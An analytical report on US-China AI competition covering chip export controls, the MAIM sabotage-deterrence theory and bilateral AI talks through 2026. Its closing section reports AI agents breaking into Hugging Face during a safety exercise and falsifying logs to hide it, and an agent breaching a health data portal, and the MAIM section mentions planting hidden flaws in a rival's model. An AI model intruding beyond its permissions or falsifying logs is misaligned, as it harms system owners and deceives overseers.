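An equivalent for AI might be a promise not to attack a rival's nuclear command systems with AI cyber tools. Nobody would have to decide which models were military, and both states could still use AI to repair their own software. But violations would be harder to detect on a computer network than in orbit. Intruders may stay hidden for months, and the evidence of who sent them is often circumstantial, as it was for the hackers who used Claude in 2025. A state might discover the intrusion only when its command system failed in a crisis. In the game's terms, such a promise has a low m, so it does little to protect a state whose rival cheats.

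Promises about how governments make decisions are even harder to check. When the United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, neither gained a way to watch the other's command post. Such a promise may still hold if keeping it is in each state's own interest. Fujimoto and Benz cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. His judgment protected both countries. They suggest that each state should want its rivals to keep people in control of their weapons, even though it distrusts those people, because it has more to fear from a machine whose mistakes nobody is there to question.

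## Chip export controls: denying a rival the means

A state that cannot tell what its rival does with a technology can try to keep the rival from getting it. The United States did this on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them to China. Developers need thousands of these chips to train frontier AI.

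The department already controlled chips that engineers had designed or modified for weapons. The new rule covered ordinary commercial chips for any buyer in China. According to Kot, the department's reasons were that China could use the chips to develop nuclear weapons and advanced missiles, to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to violate human rights. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the aim was to weaken China's military and not to separate the two economies. But Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, two export control experts whom Kot quotes, concluded that Washington now saw China's ability to make advanced chips as a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use."

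### Why officials stopped telling buyers apart

Vaynman and Volpe treat distinguishability mainly as a property of a technology. Kot examines a country's institutions, looking at how far private firms have to serve the state's aims (state-business relations) and how far civilian and military industries share technology, staff and factories (civil-military integration). These two features help explain why Taiwan's long dominance in making advanced chips troubles the United States less than China's recent progress does.

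Under Xi Jinping, both features gave foreign governments more reason for suspicion. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist national intelligence work. State bodies have bought "golden shares" in technology companies, stakes of about 1 percent that give the state influence over company decisions. A stake in ByteDance's main Chinese company let the internet regulator put an official on the board. In 2016 the government made "military-civil fusion", the use of civilian companies, researchers and money for defense, a national strategy.

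It is less clear how far the strategy has succeeded. According to official Chinese sources, under 3.5 percent of relevant civilian firms took part in military development and production in 2016. However, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020 and found that private companies made up 61 percent of the known suppliers. Most were small and new, so the finding is weak evidence about giants such as Alibaba.

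Kot contrasts the resulting rivalry with the classic security dilemma.

| | Classic security dilemma | Dual-use security dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Where capabilities come from** | Each state builds its own | States depend on one another's suppliers |
| **What alarms a state** | Its rival's growing military strength | Its rival's growing technological strength |
| **What it cannot tell** | Whether weapons are for attack or defense | Whether the technology has a military use at all |
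| **How it responds** | It builds up its arms | It uses economic measures, such as subsidies and export controls |

Because the United States and China trade, either can respond to the other's progress by cutting off supplies as well as by building more itself. When the United States restricts exports, Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether it wants to slow China's military or its economy. Kot points out that scholars disagree about whether export controls are defensive, because they keep technology from a possible enemy, or offensive, because they damage the enemy's industry.

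Kot's history of American policy includes a period when distinguishability did not matter. In the 1980s the United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, Washington banned arms sales to China but kept trading with civilian buyers there. Under a system that began in 1996, the limit on the power of computers that American companies could sell to China without a license was 3.5 times as high for civilian buyers as for the military. Even in 2020, about 98 percent of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use goods that went to China needed no license.

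The Entity List was one tool for keeping the two kinds of buyer apart. It is a register of foreign companies and people whom American exporters may not supply with controlled goods without permission. It began in 1997 with parties linked to weapons of mass destruction, and the government widened it in 2007. Kot counted 132 Chinese entries for military use in May 2019, just before Washington added the telecommunications company Huawei, and 712 in March 2025. But a listed company could reappear under another name, and checking what buyers did with their purchases was slow and expensive. In Kot's account, officials came to think that listing companies one at a time was inadequate and turned to controls on China as a whole.

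The sequence fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the two countries became rivals and everything else followed from that. Kot measures how threatened American officials felt by how strict the export controls were, so the study cannot separately show that fear caused the controls. The Huawei case is also mixed evidence. Officially, Washington listed the company mainly for breaking sanctions on Iran, and Kot adds that Washington wanted concessions in trade talks.

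Kot warns that relying on one case limits how widely the theory applies and may exaggerate the contrast between Chinese state capitalism and American free markets. Some scholars Kot cites think the United States mixes public and private institutions in defense more deeply than China does. An analyst in Beijing could apply the same two tests to the United States, whose army relies on commercial AI models and whose government blacklisted Anthropic for setting limits on how its models could be used.

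### Licensed sales of the H200

Washington has since changed the rules several times, first tightening them and then partly reversing course.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds, with an explicit reference to military-civil fusion |
| January 2025 | A framework sorts all countries into three tiers, to stop chips from reaching China through others; the Trump administration withdraws it in May |
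| April 2025 | A ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Limits on chips for overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

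Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions in the January rule. Shipments to China could not exceed half the seller's shipments to American customers, or reduce the supply available to those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff.

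The Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips by May 11, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures in November. Critics noticed that four companies on the Pentagon's list of firms with Chinese military ties had received about 31 percent of the approvals.

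That percentage depends on which version of the list is used. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent, with 150,000 chips, was on the list when officials approved the sales. The Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD in February, withdrawn them, and then listed them again in June. The share was 17 percent on the earlier list. The Pentagon's reversals show that Kot's distinction is hard to draw, even for the officials responsible for it.

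Far fewer chips reached China than the approvals allowed, and nobody has published a total. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price.

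The gap between chips approved and chips delivered affects how quickly a company can train a model. An H200 is roughly as fast as the chips in the earlier example of a limit on training runs. Under the same assumptions, Tencent's 150,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days, while a company with 10,000 would need about 290 days.

On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments but did not explain why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, which he said was trying to build its own chips (Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*). A CSET researcher likewise said China had largely refused deliveries. If they are right, by the autumn Beijing was doing more than Washington to keep H200s out of China.

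The limits on overseas data centers, announced the day before, covered what may have been a much larger source of computing power than licensed sales to China, which had been running at less than $10 billion a year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the limits could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year. Nvidia expects other customers to make up the lost sales.

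*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay critical of the controls, argues that no government would let its military suppliers send sensitive data to a foreign data center. That is probably true, but the country's army could still run a model at home that a civilian company had trained abroad.

Earlier in November, Bessent criticized the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against the "leakage" of chips (International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*). On November 20, after returning from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he said the proper restrictions were now in place and Trump had drawn a "very firm line" at the H200. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes his broader reasoning that the best protection against foreign AI is for American laboratories to keep "their substantial lead".

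The government's aim has changed since 2022, from denying China a fixed military capability to keeping it a certain distance behind. The H200 is more powerful than the chips that the original rule kept from China, and it would serve a weapons designer at least as well. The new policy allows its export because American companies now have better chips.

### What the controls have achieved

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's lead and e is the rival's enmity. The dispute over the controls is largely about these two quantities. Supporters expect the controls to increase the lead. Critics think the controls increase enmity, and that the gain in the lead will not last. The numbers below are illustrative.

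| Effect of the controls | Δ | e | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| They widen the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| They widen the lead and frighten the rival | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| The rival builds its own chips and stays frightened | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

Controls therefore allow the leader to be more cautious only if they increase its lead by a larger proportion than they increase the rival's fear. The leader must also choose to be more cautious. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supports the controls because AI helps to improve AI, so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). This reasoning supports using the lead to go faster rather than to improve safety.

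The public evidence that the controls have widened the lead is suggestive at best. In April 2026, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the controls had strengthened the American advantage (House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026)). They gave no figures, and in the same statement they complained that China was getting around the controls through smuggling, distillation and remote access. The requests to sell 3.4 million chips are better evidence, because they suggest that Chinese developers wanted far more computing power than they had. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in the Cairo Review essay, said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, though he works for one of its rivals.

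China's best open-weight models trail American ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, according to the British estimate. The lag was longer in 2025, so it shrank while controls were in force, though it might have shrunk faster without them. Measuring the controls' effect would require estimating how Chinese models would have developed with free access to chips, which is difficult because developers keep their computing resources secret.

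The controls are least likely to achieve one of their original aims, slowing Chinese military planning. An army can run many open-weight models on a server with eight chips, so the 10,000 H200s that one internet company obtained would fill 1,250 such servers. Denying chips can delay the training of a better model, and perhaps the largest weapons simulations, but can hardly stop a headquarters from using a model that already exists.

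Critics have good evidence that China is trying to replace American chips, though the controls did not start the effort. Kot cites an estimate that China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry through state funds since 2014, eight years before the October rule. Beijing now seems willing to give up more for independence. It held back chips that its own companies had wanted to buy, which suggests that it fears relying on American suppliers more than a delay. Independence may take a long time. Bessent thinks China is "many years behind", and Mast says it cannot make advanced chips without foreign tools, which is why he wants tighter controls on those too (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)).

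The evidence that controls deepen Chinese fears is mostly indirect. By May 2025 China had answered with bans on exports of critical minerals, and after the November rule its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. Retaliation can be a bargaining tactic as well as a sign of fear. But China also brought up the controls when it met the United States in Geneva in 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The Cairo Review essay warns of a much worse reaction, though no event has yet tested its prediction. If Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, which makes their most advanced chips.

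The essay's further claim that American policy has blocked progress on an international safety regime is too strong. The same essay describes China presenting a new network of AI safety organizations in Paris in February 2025, and three days after Washington announced its newest controls, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in military decisions. The controls may still have narrowed the talks, since each government has less reason to share safety research that might also help the other catch up.

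Some supporters hope to use the controls as leverage. One hope, quoted in the essay, is that isolated adversaries would eventually find themselves "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Washington had a chance to try this when it reopened sales of the H200, but the published conditions cover revenue, American supply and the conduct of individual buyers, not how the Chinese government develops or uses AI. Beijing is now turning H200s away, so access to them gives Washington little leverage. Newer chips would give it more, but the United States could not offer them without giving up some of the lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

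## The proposal to deter a rival's AI project by sabotage

A state can slow a rival's AI project by using export controls to keep chips from it, but it could also attack the chips and power supplies the rival already has. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the possibility of such attacks. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They named the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

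Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to dominate others through superintelligence because it expects them to sabotage its project. The sabotage might be a cyberattack on a data center or, in an extreme case, a missile strike on the building or its power supply. The theory holds that the great powers are already in this position by default. It also holds that governments should try to make the position more stable, because it is the safest path available.

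### How reliable the threat has to be

When racing alone pays better than mutual restraint (T above R), somebody has to penalize the state that breaks out. MAIM gives that job to the rival. Let k be the chance that the rival stops a bid for dominance, and F the payoff from a failed bid. Against a rival that is holding back, a state can expect (1 − k)T + kF from racing. It restrains itself when R is at least that much, which means

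k ≥ (T − R) / (T − F).

The payoffs below are illustrative.

| What a successful bid would bring | R | T | F | Chance of being stopped that deters a bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A modest advantage | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| A large advantage | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Dominance | 5 | 20 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Dominance, but failure means war | 5 | 20 | −10 | 0.50 |

The more a state expects to gain from its AI project, the more reliable a rival's threat to sabotage it must be. A harsher penalty, such as war, makes up for some unreliability, but a war would also hurt the state that started it, so the target may not believe the threat.

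To stop a bid, the rival must notice the project, recognize that it has crossed a threshold, decide to attack and do enough damage. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, k, the chance that the rival stops the bid, is 0.66. At 80 percent, it is 0.41. The target must also know about the threat beforehand and choose to stop rather than hit back.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank IAPS, Delaney quantifies a similar chain. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China sabotages its project, but the logic applies to any pair of rivals. Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete in AI.

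| Claim, assuming that the claims above it are true | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

Delaney offers these as one analyst's judgments, but they show how demanding the theory is. For the claims to have an even chance of all being true, each would need a probability of about 79 percent.

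### Seeing the project and recognizing the threshold

Large data centers are hard to hide, and Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American work closely because American companies probably can't keep its spies out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that reliable observation is harder than the theory's supporters acknowledge. Even a spy who can see what a laboratory is building now can't tell what it will lead to. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Beijing could have accurate reports and still miss their significance.

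False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed projects. Suppose an intelligence agency examines 200 large AI projects, of which 10 are bids for dominance, and judges each one correctly nine times in ten. It would catch 9 of the 10 bids but also flag 19 ordinary projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Even 90 percent accuracy may be optimistic, because AI projects are hard to tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce the guesswork, but these would carry the same risk of disclosing secrets as treaty inspections.

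The threshold is no easier to define. One candidate is the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI. But Delaney points out that this would happen gradually. A state in the lead could add a few more chips and make each training run slightly longer than the last, so that no single step seemed to justify a war.

Delaney's survey, which draws partly on a published reply to the theory's critics, also gives two answers to this objection. First, a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if it could intrude without consequences. Second, a saboteur can start small, so that its target learns from the first attacks where the limit is. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because both sides can see the plane on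 radar and know where the border runs, whereas two governments could disagree about how capable a model is and how capable it may become.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a stricter requirement, which is that rivals must be able to detect and interrupt AI development at a point where doing so would prevent AI from becoming smarter than people. An early threshold leaves more time to act but would cover many commercial models. A later threshold would cover fewer, but the dangerous system may be nearly finished before anyone agrees that it exists.

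The political scientist Sarah Kreps draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organization RAND, she argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are likely to miscalculate. Faster development could therefore make relations more stable, whereas MAIM would deliberately lengthen the ambiguous period. Her argument assumes that the arrival of AGI would make clear what each state can do, which is doubtful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AGI may not emerge at a single moment or in plain view.

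### What an attack could achieve

Delaney ranks possible attacks by severity. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers are the mildest, followed by sabotage that nobody admits to, such as hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, and then the assassination of leading researchers. Conventional missile strikes rank higher, followed by nuclear strikes on AI facilities. The most severe attacks are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States.

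*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first response to the theory. Michael Mazarr later summarized its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wrote that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. And a country that thought it could reach superintelligence before it was attacked would have a strong reason to hurry.

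But a saboteur may not need to hit hundreds of targets. Delaney counts a six-month delay as success, and notes that the most advanced computing power is concentrated in relatively few places. If the four- to seven-month lag that British testers found in cyber skills is typical of the wider AI race, a six-month delay could erase most or all of the leader's advantage. However, such a short lag also weakens the motive for sabotage. A state that expects to catch up within months, or to steal the leader's model, has little reason to risk a war.

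The leader could also make itself harder to hit by moving its chips underground or spreading a training run over many sites. Delaney replies that this would be slow and expensive, so it might give the rival time to catch up even if the defenses worked. A rival that waited to attack until the training run was over would have to find every copy of the finished model.

Secret sabotage may also fail to deter because engineers may mistake a corrupted training run for an ordinary bug. The target would then lose time without learning what the attacker will not tolerate. To send a warning, the attacker has to let the target know who was responsible, which invites retaliation. Delaney suggests one attack that works better when it is made public. China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and commanders might then be afraid to use the model for anything important.

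### Whether the target would back down

Delaney expects American leaders to prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, since most of what the country wants does not require dominance over China. They could also present a slowdown as their own decision about safety rather than a surrender to threats. China would make this easier if it limited its own projects too. If it sabotaged American laboratories while expanding its own, the United States would be much more likely to retaliate.

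There are also reasons to expect escalation. Giving in to sabotage would look weak, and that alone might win the argument in Washington for officials who favor confrontation. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might mistake a real one for a bluff. Delaney thinks China could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and escalating gradually. But each attack would give the United States another grievance, and as these accumulate, its government may find it harder to compromise.

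China's decision also depends on what it thinks the United States would do with superintelligence. If Beijing believed that its government would survive an American victory, it could safely wait. Delaney considers an American promise to that effect but doubts that it would hold, because a state that powerful would no longer face the ordinary international pressures that keep states to their word. One suggestion is to build the promise into the models by training them to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that such limits would be unwelcome in Washington.

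In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and the right stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into workable deterrence. This is a good answer to critics who treat MAIM as a policy that governments could simply decline, but it does not show that the measures would be enough. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a formal game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, though the possibility of striking first makes the situation less stable. When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, the players can have reason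 to cooperate.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state must not do** | Launch a nuclear attack | Gain a lead in AI large enough to dominate others |
| **How its rival would know** | It would detect missiles or explosions | It would have to judge where a project was heading |
| **When the rival responds** | After the attack | Before the feared harm |
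| **What makes the response likely** | Enough weapons survive in submarines, silos and mobile launchers | The rival finds the right targets, can reach them and accepts the risk of war |

Unlike a state retaliating after a nuclear attack, a state that sabotages a rival's AI project acts before the harm has happened, so it has to prove, at least to itself, what the rival intends. In this respect, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is closer to Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor than to mutual assured destruction. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

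Nuclear weapons also make it less clear that superintelligence would be decisive. Delaney notes that governments can keep nuclear command systems off other networks, and that even an ingenious attack on an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. If China trusts its arsenal to survive, it has less to fear from American superintelligence and less reason to sabotage its development. MAIM therefore requires China to believe that superintelligence would overcome its nuclear deterrent, and the United States to fear nuclear war enough to accept sabotage. These beliefs are compatible only because the sabotage would happen before superintelligence existed, while nuclear weapons still worked as a deterrent.

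### Why the threat requires frontier AI

The mildest attacks on Delaney's list are cyberattacks, and frontier models are becoming the best tools for planning them. A state that stopped developing these models would gradually lose its ability to get into a rival's data centers, because the rival would be using newer models to find and fix security flaws. It would also have weaker tools for sorting the intelligence that shows what the rival is building. A state therefore has to keep pace with the leading AI developer to keep its threat of sabotage credible. Each state can then describe its next model as insurance against the other's bid for dominance, and neither can tell whether the other is being honest.

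In theory, both states could stop advancing their AI once it was capable enough for sabotage but still well short of superintelligence. Nobody knows whether those two levels of capability are far apart. The programming skill that made Claude Mythos Preview good at attacking software is also one of the main skills an AI system would need to improve AI.

Cyber weapons are also hard to use as a visible threat. A state can parade a missile without weakening it, but if it shows a rival how it would break into a data center, the rival's engineers will fix the vulnerability. The threat therefore has to stay vague, and the target may reasonably doubt it, especially since no public test has shown that a model can beat an alert defender. A state can threaten missile strikes without frontier AI, but these are the attacks most likely to start a war.

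Delaney lists steps that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might support. One is for laboratories not to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch their projects and disrupt them without missiles. But a foreign government that can break in and corrupt a training run may also be able to copy the model. A criminal group may be able to copy it too, and MAIM has no way to deter thieves who have no AI project to lose.

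### Why a data center is a poor target

A data center used to train a new model may also store hospital records, process payments and run software for the armed forces. An attacker that wanted only to delay the training run could cut off an intensive care unit or a military headquarters. The target's leaders, seeing several services fail at once, could not be sure that the attack was limited or over. Delaney likewise warns that AI facilities are so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may look more aggressive than the attacker intended.

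Governments have started to treat commercial data centers as targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already at war with the United States, so the attacks are weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react to one in peacetime.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large AI data centers in remote places. Delaney adds that they should be apart from critical civilian and military facilities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. This would make the most dangerous projects easier to distinguish and less integrated with everything else, the two conditions that made limits on missiles possible. That makes the proposal one of the more useful parts of the theory, and it could help inspectors even if nobody threatened sabotage.

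Keeping AI projects in separate data centers has obvious drawbacks. Once training was over, a company would want to use its expensive chips for paying customers, and the data center would again serve hospitals and the army. A government that separated its projects would also show its rival which sites to attack. Separation makes sense only if the government fears an accidental war more than losing the projects.

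### How beliefs affect the decision to attack

A government's willingness to attack depends heavily on what it thinks it would lose by waiting. Suppose it values successful sabotage that goes unanswered at 2, a war at −10 and a rival's victory in the race at 0. It will attack only if it puts the chance of war below 17 percent. If it instead expects the rival's victory to end its independence, and values that at −8, it will accept a chance of war as high as 83 percent, even if the rival's project is the same.

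*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that tempt states to attack before the balance of power shifts, and applies them to AGI. The paper finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI), and also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

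According to Import AI, it seems plainly right for advisers to tell governments how powerful AI may become, but leaders who believe them may be more willing to start a war. This dilemma is harder for supporters of MAIM, because China cannot deter a bid for superintelligence that it does not take seriously. Delaney therefore lists raising China's concern about the race among the steps they might favor. The belief that AI could become this powerful makes a threat of sabotage credible, but it is also the belief most likely to make a government carry out that threat by mistake.

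RAND has tried to observe this effect in exercises that ask participants to advise the American government after news of a possible AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An official might use those procedures to question whether the intelligence is right. Participants in an exercise do not face the consequences of a war, so their advice is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it suggests that belief in a short deadline can weaken the checks on a false alarm.

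American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks openly. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI would not by itself make a country dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. He nevertheless urges Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. In an extreme case, he says, the government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centers, even before AGI exists, while weighing the risk of a general war. Such planning might reveal how unattractive the option is, but a Chinese official who read the report could still take it as a reason to disperse China's data centers and speed up its work on AGI.

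Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a different way to cope with a rival's progress. They want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, however fast the technology advances. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. In the game's terms, it raises S, the payoff from restraining alone, so a state risks less by checking an alarming report before acting on it. It also works without a clear threshold or accurate knowledge of the rival's laboratories. Its main limitation is that some preparations, such as better defenses against missiles or drones, could look threatening to China.

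## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China first held high-level talks about AI in November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI, and Biden and Xi authorized their officials to pursue it.

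### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and steered the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another American attempt to hold China back. The meeting ended without an agreement.

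Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the United States had cut China off from advanced chips nineteen months earlier and now wanted to discuss the dangers of the AI built with them. Sullivan also thought that American fears of losing control of AI seemed abstract in Beijing, because Chinese companies were concentrating on using AI across the economy.

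At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not cover conventional weapons, cyber operations or AI models themselves. Sullivan valued it as a sign that the two countries "could actually do something on AI."

Accounts of the agreement's scope differ. The Los Angeles Times writes that both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, describes a narrower promise covering only the decision to use them. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack and the networks that carry orders. A state that used AI to interpret radar signals but left the launch decision to its president would break the broader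 promise but not the narrower one.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. One senior official compared the proposed channel to those the two countries already had in other fields, but said nobody had yet decided how formal it would be.

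Mythos could alarm both governments because Chinese banks and ministries run much of the same software as American ones. Chinese developers also saw from it how far ahead Anthropic was. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair."

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at the summit but signed no agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). American policymakers were part of the difficulty. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said before the summit that they gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they believed they were in a race that only one country could win.

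### The September agreement

Incidents over the summer gave the proposed channel a clearer purpose. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

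Nothing public suggests that a government ordered either intrusion, but a foreign victim might suspect that one did. If AI agents from an American laboratory got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an attack that came from the United States and used the kind of tool an intelligence agency might choose. It would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether anyone had meant to attack. An early call from Washington could help, provided Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation.

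Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the idea with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on September 20. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the main risks, including agents that escape control and non-state attackers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

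The White House published the results late on September 25, after Xi's visit to Washington. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, meet again by November and set up a channel for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the channel is meant for current models as well as future ones. The announcement did not make clear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other.

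The trade talks are a useful place to discuss AI because they already have senior leaders and a regular schedule, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt them. The treasury secretary and the vice premier also don't command the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, whose activities cause much of the suspicion that talks on AI are meant to reduce.

### How an incident channel would work

Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that before the United States and China could warn each other about AI accidents, each would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

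Triolo suggests that the trigger be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in the United States or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. The breach in Australia would meet Triolo's test only if the agent had also entered a system in one of the two countries.

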